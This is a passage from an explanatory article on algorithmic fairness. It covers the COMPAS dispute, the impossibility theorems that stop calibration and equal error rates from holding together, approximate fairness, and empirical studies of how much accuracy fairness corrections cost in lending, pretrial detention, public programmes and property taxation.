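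A limit on error is easier to apply than a limit on information measured in bits. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) shows that under independence, where both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate, since every surplus or missing approval is a mistake. If the base rates are 0.2 apart, the two groups' differences between selection rate and base rate must sum to at least 0.2, and so must their error rates.

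A bank that knew exactly who would repay, but had to lend to 500 people in each group, would reach this minimum. It would refuse 100 repayers in A and lend to 100 non-repayers in B, an error rate of 10% in each group. The actual test is far above the minimum. With 500 loans per group, its error rates are 24.3% each and sum to 48.6%. The minimum is therefore most relevant to very accurate models. It also weights both groups equally, whatever their size, so a model can have a low overall error rate but a high one in a small group.

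If the selection rates are approximately equal, the minimum falls by the difference between them. Zhao and Gordon trained adversarial networks on the Adult dataset, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, and varied how much weight the training gave to hiding sex.

| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
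| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Most of the gap closed with a loss of less than one point of accuracy. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely narrowed the gap further. Zhao and Gordon had also proved that scrubbing helps to equalise the groups' error rates if the best decision rule is similar in both groups and the outcome is not too noisy. On Adult, the error rates remained 10.6 to 11.6 points apart at every weight.

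Some of the loss in such experiments comes from the method rather than the data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, a 2025 paper, derives the maximum information that can survive perfect erasure and constructs erasure functions that preserve that much. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more useful information in embeddings from more capable models, which separate concepts better. Better erasure methods and embeddings can reduce the avoidable loss, but the limits set by the base rates remain.

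### Residualising a predictive feature

The loss from residualisation has a simple formula. Lin and Booth compare the share of variation in an outcome that a linear model explains before and after the subtraction. With one feature and two groups, the fraction of explained variance that disappears is

q(1 − q)μ² / (q(1 − q)μ² + σ²),

where q is the share of people in one of the groups, μ is the difference between the group averages and σ² is the variance within each group.

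If credit histories average 12 years in group A and 8 years in group B, then μ = 4. If the groups are equally large and the standard deviation within each is 4 years, the fraction is 4/(4 + 16), so residualising discards 20% of what credit history explains. If the standard deviation is 2 years, residualising discards half.

Lin and Booth also simulated extreme cases. After residualisation, the model explained only 13% of the variance when the group averages were 6 units apart, and 5% when they were 10 units apart. By their formula, it would have explained at least 97% in both cases before residualisation. (The paper gives the variance within groups as 2, but these results fit the formula only if it is 1.) Groups that far apart barely overlap, so few real features would lose this much signal.

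The formula assumes that an extra year of credit history predicts the same thing about repayment whether it reflects a difference between groups or within one. If the difference between the group averages were unrelated to repayment, subtracting it would remove noise and improve the predictions.

How much useful signal is lost depends mostly on which features contain it. In another simulation, Lin and Booth generated three yes-or-no features and increased a penalty on predictions that depended on the group. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature that differed between the groups, the error ranged from about 10% to 30% as the penalty grew. When it depended mainly on a feature with the same distribution in both groups, the error stayed between about 18% and 25%.

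### Removing a redundant feature

The losses so far have come from removing information that helps predict the outcome. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Fereshte Khani describes two ways this can happen. The removed feature may have added real information, or removing it may have damaged other features. Khani also identifies a third cause of lost accuracy, too little training data. In that case, removing a feature can reduce accuracy even though the remaining features completely determine the outcome.

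Khani and Liang (2020) demonstrate this with a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The feature s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ is redundant because the three z-values determine it. The model trains on a single case, with z = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this case perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as researchers believe neural networks tend to do.

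Without s, the model learns the weights (2, 0, 0). With s, it can split the work between z₁ and s, giving each a weight of 1, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting the definition of s shows that this is equivalent to the weights (2, 2, −2). The true weights are (2, 2, 2), so the model with s is exactly right about z₂ and further off on z₃ than the model without it. Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper has these the wrong way round, but its table and later discussion agree with the arithmetic.)

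In general, Khani and Liang prove that removing the redundant feature increases the error when its relationship to the outcome is much the same in the parts of the data the model has and hasn't seen. They also prove that removal can still do harm when the training data is balanced so that the outcome is unrelated to the redundant feature.

They then tested the idea on CelebA by having a network predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, given a photograph and a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. The network had only 1,000 labelled examples, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

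| People in the photographs | Share | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The overall drop was one point, but removing the input caused much larger changes in both directions, helping people who didn't fit the usual pattern and hurting those who did. Similarly, when Khani and Liang hid identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" from a classifier of toxic comments, overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", the classifier missed many more of the toxic ones, lowering accuracy on them by 40 points, and wrongly flagged far fewer of the others, raising accuracy on them by 19 points.

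Removing one input can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang measured how often the lipstick model's prediction was correct for every value of the earrings input. Removing hair colour from the model's inputs lowered this figure from 68.5% to 66.7%.

Much of this loss is recoverable, unlike the loss set by base rates. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the redundant feature shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new model on them without that input. The new model's overall accuracy was 83.2%, close to the original 83.5%, and it was correct for 58.7% of the people who wore only earrings.

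## Why can the main fairness criteria not all be met at once?

The conflict between fairness criteria became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts. Defendants booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and COMPAS turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which described the COMPAS software as biased against black people. ProPublica's reporters had compiled records of defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014. They then collected data on new arrests up to the end of March 2016, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The accompanying methodology, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues,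 2016), reported that the scores correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but violent reoffending only 20% of the time.

The main accusation concerned how errors were distributed between black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, which ProPublica defined as anything above 4. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were a little over half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

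Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, pointed out that among defendants with high-risk scores, about the same share reoffended in both groups. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 of the defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off from 4 upwards, but the error rates were unequal. They were also clearly unequal at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had suggested because they considered ProPublica's too low.

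The counts below, from Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, help to explain how this can happen.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,695 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
| High-risk score | 2,174 (58.8%) | 854 (34.8%) |

Suppose exactly 62% of the defendants scored as high-risk in each group reoffended, so that predictive parity holds. The other 38%, 826 black and 325 white defendants, are false positives. In total, 1,794 black and 1,488 white defendants did not reoffend, so the false-positive rates are 46% and 22%. Northpointe divided the false positives by the number of defendants with high-risk scores, while ProPublica divided them by the number who did not reoffend.

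Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentence lengths. If a high-risk score added 12 months to a sentence, the 24-point gap in this illustration would make sentences for black defendants who did not reoffend an average of 2.9 months longer than those for white defendants who did not reoffend.

Miconi points out a third discrepancy, which participants in the dispute had largely overlooked. The tool gave 114 high-risk scores for every 100 reoffenders among black defendants, and 88 for every 100 among white defendants. By this measure it was harsher on black defendants, even though defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

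The problem is much older than COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that these definitions could not all hold at once.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova explained the COMPAS figures with one equation. For a group with base rate p,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

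The false-positive rate can be derived from counts in a group of N people, which has pN × TPR true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false-positive rate.

In the loan example, where "positive" means getting the loan, the equation gives

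- for group A, 0.6/0.4 × 0.143/0.857 × 0.8 = 0.2
- for group B, 0.4/0.6 × 0.273/0.727 × 0.8 = 0.2.

The false-positive rates are equal only because the PPVs, 85.7% and 72.7%, differ by just enough to offset the different base rates.

Suppose the bank wants a PPV of 80% and a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups. The last two factors multiply to 0.2 in each group, so the false-positive rate must be 1.5 × 0.2 = 30% in A and 0.667 × 0.2 = 13.3% in B. The bank would lend to 480 people who would repay and 120 who would not in A, and to 320 who would repay and 80 who would not in B. This would also satisfy Miconi's measure, since the number of loans would equal the number of repayers in each group. But a non-repayer in A would be more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in B.

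The identity requires some inequality between the groups but doesn't determine which measure will be unequal. With the COMPAS base rates, equal PPVs and equal true-positive rates would make the false-positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. In the illustration above it was 2.1 times as high, because the true-positive rate was also higher for black defendants, at 71% against 55%. A different tool could have had equal false-positive rates and equal PPVs, but it would have missed a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

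### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- the same average score in both groups among people with the outcome
- the same average score in both groups among people without it.

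The last two conditions together are a weaker form of separation, because they compare only averages. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The theorem holds whether the score comes from a formula that uses group membership, a formula that doesn't, or a human judge.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

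(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

In the loan example this gives x = 1.5(1 − y) for group A and x = 0.667(1 − y) for group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone who would repay has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

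The bank's test shows why imperfect evidence causes the conflict. Repayers are four times as likely to pass as non-repayers, so a pass multiplies the odds of repayment by four in either group. But the odds before the test are 1.5 in A and 0.667 in B, so a pass raises the chance of repayment to 85.7% in A and 72.7% in B. If the bank uses these calibrated scores, repayers' scores average 74.0% in A and 61.0% in B, and non-repayers' scores average 39.0% in A and 26.0% in B. With perfect evidence, the starting odds would not affect the scores.

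### How large the conflict is

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn the theorem into a quantity. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

Imbalance measures gaps between groups in average score among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration measures gaps between groups in outcome among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums, with more weight where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. The difference in group share is group A's share of repayers minus its share of non-repayers, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the loan example.

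| Score | Gap at the same outcome | Gap at the same score | Mean squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind (80% for a pass, 20% for a fail) | 0 | 13 points | 0.160 | 0.0320 |
| Calibrated in each group | 13 points | 0 | 0.156 | 0.0312 |

Adding group information moves almost the whole amount from one column to the other and reduces the total slightly, because the predictions become a little more accurate. A correction that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can therefore only move unfairness between the columns, and one that raises the error increases the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's tests on COMPAS data, methods from two standard fairness toolkits tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, along with the total. Giving the models more features reduced both the error and the total.

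The total is a limited measure of fairness, though. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a score could have a low total while treating both groups badly in different ways. The total also leaves out independence.

### The three pairs of criteria

Two of the three main criteria are enough to cause a conflict when base rates differ, although the price varies from pair to pair.

**Separation and sufficiency** can hold together only for a perfect predictor. This is the COMPAS conflict, and both theorems above concern versions of it.

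**Independence and separation** can both hold only if the score has no predictive signal, as follows from the earlier identity for selection rates. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, adds that under separation the gap in selection rates between groups is always smaller than the gap in base rates, but not zero. This is because the selection-rate gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the predictive signal, which is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect test.

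**Independence and sufficiency** cannot both hold when base rates differ, even for a perfect score. If each score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups, and the scores were distributed the same way in both, the groups would have the same base rate. Giving everyone the same score satisfies independence but not sufficiency, because 60% of people with that score would repay in A and 40% in B.

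These results depend on the full criteria. Equal PPV, which is half of sufficiency, is compatible with equal selection rates. For example, the bank could lend to 440 people in each group, 320 of whom would repay. In B, these 440 are the people who pass. In A, the bank would have to reject 218 of the 560 people who pass and lend to 98 who fail, deliberately making worse decisions to match B.

### Equalising only one kind of error

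A bank that insists on calibration can still meet part of separation. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves that a calibrated score can satisfy one equal-error condition, such as the same average score for repayers in both groups, but cannot satisfy two different ones unless it predicts perfectly.

Pleiss and colleagues propose a method that discards information about a random share of the group with the lower error, giving each of these people the group's base rate as a score. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate. The researchers show that no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors, provided that nobody can improve the predictions for the other group.

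Closing the gap between repayers in two groups can greatly widen the gap between non-repayers. In the loan example, repayers' scores average 74.0% in A and 61.0% in B. To lower the average for repayers in A to 61.0%, the bank would have to ignore the test for 93% of the applicants in A and score them all at 60%, which would not raise anyone's score in B. Non-repayers in A would then average 58.4%, so the gap between non-repayers in the two groups would grow from 13 points to 32.

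Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. In the heart disease data, middle-aged and older adults already had nearly equal weighted error rates, so the scores needed little change. On the Adult income data, the method equalised the false-negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in their false-positive rates. It failed on COMPAS because, even if every white defendant had received the same uninformative score, white defendants who did not reoffend would still have had a lower average score than black defendants who did not reoffend.

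### Accepting small differences

Few regulators or engineers would insist on exact equality if false-positive rates were 20% and 21%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet their three conditions even approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, though "approximately" allows a good deal of variation.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) measured how much easier the criteria are to meet when they only have to hold approximately. They varied the false-positive rate, false-negative rate and PPV in steps of one percentage point, and counted the combinations that differed between two groups by no more than a chosen tolerance. Across all pairs of base rates, raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many such combinations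 when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

They then searched five real datasets for solutions. For each task, they checked whether any set of people met the fairness limits with a PPV of 70%, and how large a share of the population that set could include.

| Prediction task | Groups | Base rates | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese loan default | women, men | 20.9%, 24.2% | any |
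| Ukrainian maths exam | rural, urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5% to 90% |
| Bangladeshi diabetes risk | women, men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian German-language exam | rural, urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | none |

These results are too optimistic for someone building a model. Bell and colleagues' program chose people using their true outcomes, so it shows that a suitable set exists, but not that a model could find it from the available features.

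A fixed tolerance is also easier to meet when a bank lends to fewer people. As the number of loans falls towards zero, so do the true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups, and the gaps between them shrink automatically. With its existing test, the bank could get all three measures within 5 points by cutting its loans from 1,000 to 440:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 242 | 198 |
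| True-positive rate | 31% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 14% | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 76.9% | 72.7% |

Only 330 repayers would get loans, compared with 800 before, and the false-positive rate in A would still be more than 1.5 times the rate in B. A more detailed score would let the bank pick the safest applicants instead of rejecting people at random, so the loss could be smaller. A tolerance stated as a ratio would also be harder to meet this way.

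### Weakening calibration

Another option is to replace calibration with a weaker criterion, base rate tracking, which requires only that the average score minus the base rate be the same in every group. Scoring everyone in A at 70% and everyone in B at 50% would satisfy it, even though each score is 10 points above the group's base rate.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that this weaker condition conflicts with equal average scores in the same way, with the same two exceptions. Using x and y as before, a group's average score minus its base rate is

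x − p(x + 1 − y).

If x and y are equal across groups but p is not, the result can be the same in both groups only if x + 1 − y = 0, which again means perfect prediction. The bank's group-blind score has x = 0.32 and y = 0.68 in both groups, but its average is 6.4 points too low in A (53.6%) and 6.4 points too high in B (46.4%). Stewart and colleagues show that comparing ratios instead of differences doesn't avoid the problem.

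### Changing the problem

Some proposals avoid the theorems by changing one of their assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, who require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the final decision. In the loan example, the bank can meet both requirements by lending to anyone with a calibrated score above 50%, which selects everyone who passes in both groups and keeps the error rates equal. But the decisions still fail sufficiency, and a bank that knows these scores can still have a financial reason to refuse everyone in B, as it did when a default cost three times what a good loan earned.

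A score can also be calibrated and treat people with the same outcome equally when outcomes have more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score shows only whether it is in the lower or upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The score is then calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score. This could happen when a bank predicts what fraction of a loan each applicant would repay, but only if repayment within each half did not differ by group. Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the two criteria again cannot both be met.

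The theorems treat base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* constructs a model in which a rule can therefore achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups differ in their costs and in how informative the evidence about them is. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the resulting behaviour, so if the predictions remain imperfect but useful, the rule must work by making the base rates equal. Such a rule exists in the model, but a lender or court might not be able to find one in practice.

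### Why no finite checklist is complete

In May 2026, Matsui Smola and Smola published a theorem about the limits of auditing a model against a list of compatible fairness criteria. They call it the Pokémon theorem because an auditor can never catch all the criteria, however many are on the list.

In its basic form, a fairness criterion requires some function of people's features to have the same average in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the entire difference between the groups' distributions as one vector, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it when δ is perpendicular to that direction. If the groups differ, δ is not zero, so even if they satisfy every criterion on a finite list, they fail the one that points along δ itself.

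For example, suppose that half the applicants in group A have 8 years of credit history and half have 12, while everyone in group B has 10. Both groups average 10 years, but the average of the squared values is 104 for A and 100 for B. An auditor could check both averages, but other pairs of groups would pass both checks and still differ.

Unlike the theorems about COMPAS, this theorem doesn't involve a conflict. Every criterion on the list can hold, and the base rates can be equal. It also doesn't show that the remaining difference is large. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, adding well-chosen criteria steadily reduces the largest difference that could remain. In their test on COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria.

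The paper's statement that no finite checklist can certify fairness is therefore too broad. It holds if fairness requires two groups to be alike in every measurable respect, but the failed criterion might concern a feature that doesn't affect anyone's loan. The theorem also doesn't cover causal definitions of fairness or definitions that compare individuals. For a yes-or-no decision, one or two comparisons are enough to verify independence, separation or sufficiency.

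## How much accuracy do fairness corrections cost in practice?

Researchers measure a correction's effect by applying it to real records and comparing the decisions with those of an uncorrected model. Their results range from an estimated 9% increase in violent crime to no measurable loss. In property taxation, the changes that made assessments more accurate usually also made them fairer.

### Violent crime in Broward County

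Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made an early estimate in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), using data from the COMPAS dispute. They studied whom a court should detain before trial, using ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants. They trained their own risk model on everything in the records except race. It predicted arrests for violent crime within two years slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, and adding race did not improve its predictions.

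If a court considers detaining one person as bad as a fraction c of a violent crime, it should detain everyone whose risk of committing one is above c. For a given number of detentions, a single threshold for all defendants therefore prevents the most violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule that equalizes detention rates or false-positive rates across groups generally needs a different threshold for each group.

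The study fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, chose the thresholds on 70% of the data and measured the results on the rest. The figures are averages over 100 random splits, and "lower-risk" defendants are those who would have been released under the single threshold.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are lower-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
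| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, meeting the first requirement means detaining 51 lower-risk people instead of 51 higher-risk people. But the single threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

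Equal base rates would not necessarily remove this conflict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. A single threshold still led to a higher detention rate for that group.

### Four public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports a very different result for models that decide who gets help. One model chose 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, with a history of mental health needs and a risk of returning to jail, so that the county could offer them support. Another chose apartment buildings in San Jose, California, for safety inspections, and a third chose 10,000 students in El Salvador who were at risk of dropping out. The fourth task, based on public data, was a hypothetical programme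 to help 1,000 projects that might miss their funding goals on DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers raise money for their classrooms.

Each programme had a fixed number of places, so Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision (positive predictive value). Their fairness criterion was equal recall (true-positive rate). In Kansas, for example, this meant that the programme should reach the same share of people who would otherwise return to jail in each racial group. In the uncorrected models, recall was about 50% higher for white people in Kansas, and the disparity between students of normal age for their grade and older students in El Salvador reached 250%.

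Rodolfa and colleagues made the correction by setting a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one, as a real programme would have to. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four tasks. None of the changes was statistically significant, but their small size is better evidence that little precision was lost, because significance tests can miss a real loss. In Kansas, the correction nearly equalised recall for black and white people. Results varied more for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort.

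### Why the costs differ

Both corrections replace people just above the threshold in one group with people just below it in the other. With accurate risk scores and a single threshold, the first replacement is almost free, because the two people have nearly the same risk. Later ones involve people further from the threshold. If groups A and B have f_A and f_B people per unit of risk near the threshold, moving n places from one group to the other loses about

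n²/2 × (1/f_A + 1/f_B)

correct selections. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and each group has ten people for every percentage point of risk. Moving 50 places shifts each threshold by five points and loses 2.5 correct selections, or half a point of precision. Moving 25 places loses only a quarter as much.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that having few places to fill helped keep the accuracy loss small in their studies. A programme that can select few people has a high threshold, with many people who need help on both sides of it, so small shifts in the thresholds can equalise recall. The programme in El Salvador selected about 3% of students, whereas the court in the Broward County study detained 30% of defendants. This explanation remains a hypothesis, since precision also held steady at every list size they tried in Kansas. They add that the loss could be larger where a model predicts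 much better for one group than for another.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the fairness criterion. Equal recall lets a programme give more places to a group with more need, so it conflicts less with accurate prediction than equal selection rates do.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. Suppose 160 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and a court detains 300 people, including 80 of those 160. A 9% increase in violent crime then means that about seven more of the 160 go free, which lowers precision from 26.7% to 24.3%. That drop of 2.4 percentage points looks much smaller than 9%, but it is still larger than any Rodolfa and colleagues found in their tasks.

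The two studies also used different baselines. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared the best rules for a given risk score, and adding a requirement cannot improve on the best unrestricted rule. Rodolfa and colleagues compared fitted models on new data, where the uncorrected model was not the best possible, so a correction could happen to fix some of its mistakes. In their first test in Kansas, the change in precision averaged −0.06 points across many models, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so some models became both fairer and more accurate.

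### The fairness-accuracy frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other available model is fairer without being less accurate, or more accurate without being less fair. Suppose a bank has three models with accuracies of 80%, 78% and 77%, and selection gaps of 10, 4 and 12 points. The first two are on the frontier, so choosing between them means giving up some accuracy or some fairness. The third is not, and a bank that uses it can improve both by switching to either of the others. New data can also move the frontier by making better models available.

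In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains in US property taxes. Counties tax homes in proportion to their value, which an assessor estimates. An assessor with little information tends to guess too close to the average. For example, the assessor might value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. With a 1% tax, the first owner pays 1.5% of the home's true value and the second pays 0.83%. If better information changes the estimates to $110,000 and $290,000, the average error falls from 33% to 7%, and the owners pay 1.1% and 0.97%.

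Smith and colleagues had records of 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of US counties. In 98% of these counties, owners of cheaper homes paid a larger share of their homes' value. The researchers then ran two experiments, training a separate model for each county and testing it on the most recent year of sales.

| Information added | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved |
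|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 more features of each property, added to a model with only three | 2,059 | 908 | 907 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood, added to the county's existing assessment | 1,619 | 238 | 229 |

The second experiment is a more useful test of a reform because it starts from what assessors already do rather than from a deliberately weak model. In most counties, however, the census data significantly changed at most one of the two measures.

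More accurate assessments are not always fairer. Smith and colleagues show that if two models have the same average error, the gain in fairness from switching depends on the fall in squared error plus the increase in the spread of the assessments. The extra data tended to lower the assessments of cheap homes and raise those of expensive ones, which increased the spread. Appeals can reduce the spread. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can correct an error and still shift more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

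The property-tax results also depend on defining fairness as tax in proportion to sale price. Under that definition, perfectly accurate assessments would be perfectly fair. But a bank that predicted repayment perfectly, and lent only to people who would repay, would still have unequal selection rates if some groups repaid more often than others. The property-tax results are therefore good evidence about uneven errors, but not about how much accuracy is lost by equalizing selection rates.

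Adding data can also do more harm than good. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) studied pretrial risk assessment in Broward County and found that data on defendants' neighbourhoods barely improved prediction but substantially widened the gaps between racial and economic groups in risk scores and false-positive rates. A court could leave these data out with almost no loss of accuracy.

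In a review of research on credit scoring, Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, report that Hurlin and colleagues found that dropping a suspect feature and retraining the model can reduce accuracy considerably and still leave it unfair, partly because correlated features take the dropped feature's place. Neutralising the feature without retraining sometimes improved fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy.

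### Choosing a point on the frontier with limited data

Nobody can observe the frontier directly, because it depends on the whole population and a bank has only a sample. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse what happens when a bank must use one linear model for two groups whose features predict the outcome differently. The bank chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, then looks for the model that minimises

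λ × (error in group A) + (1 − λ) × (error in group B).

Under mild conditions, varying λ from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. A model fitted to a sample generally falls short of it. The model can also be closer to a different point on the frontier than the one the bank chose, with higher error than intended in one group and lower error in the other. In simulations, the fitted models shifted towards the middle of the frontier, so a bank that had given most of the weight to one group would get a more even compromise than it wanted.

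More data reduce the problem, but the bank has to decide whose data to collect. If it already knows how the features vary within each group, Fallah and colleagues recommend sample sizes in the ratio

n_A/n_B = λσ_Aρ_A / ((1 − λ)σ_Bρ_B),

where σ measures the noise in a group's outcomes and ρ the spread of its features. With equal weights and equal noise, a group whose features vary 2.5 times as much should supply 71% of the sample. If the bank must also learn from the sample how the features vary, and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, the samples should be closer to equal in size. All their experiments used simulated data, so they illustrate the theory but do not measure how large these errors are in real lending.

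In nine experiments with three correction methods, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020, *Debiasing classifiers*) found that corrected models usually fell short of perfect fairness on new data, and some were less fair than the originals. They explain that a fairness requirement makes a model more sensitive to the particular sample it learns from, so a partial correction sometimes produced fairer decisions on new data than a full one.

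### Levelling down

A smaller gap between groups does not necessarily mean that anyone is better off. Suppose a screening model detects 90 of every 100 future cancers in white patients but only 70 in black patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for black patients until the model detects 80, but this causes more false alarms. If the hospital will not accept more false alarms among black patients, it can equalise recall only by missing 20 more of every 100 cancers in white patients, which does not help black patients.

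Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use a similar example to explain levelling down. They argue that it follows from the usual practice of choosing the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing the most uncertain decisions in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other, closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Bringing the worse-off group all the way up loses more accuracy because it requires changing less uncertain decisions.

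They tested this with Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit from Microsoft, on the Adult income data. They equalised selection rates, true-positive rates and true-negative rates in turn, and each time the rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. A method from IBM's toolkit produced the same pattern on German credit data.

These tests do not show that the second group's loss was pointless, because in a programme with 500 places, one group can gain a place only if another loses one. A screening service or lender without a fixed number of places may be able to avoid such a loss. A 2022 computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, which Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, gives a clearer case of levelling down. Most of the methods in that study narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall in every group. The method of Pleiss and colleagues also levels down, by discarding information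 about the better-predicted group.

Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides such losses. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. With a minimum recall of 80%, the hospital could improve detection for black patients and leave white patients' recall at 90%.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

Corrections can also backfire when decision-makers guess at the information hidden from them. Many US states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms but let them check an applicant's record later. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record.

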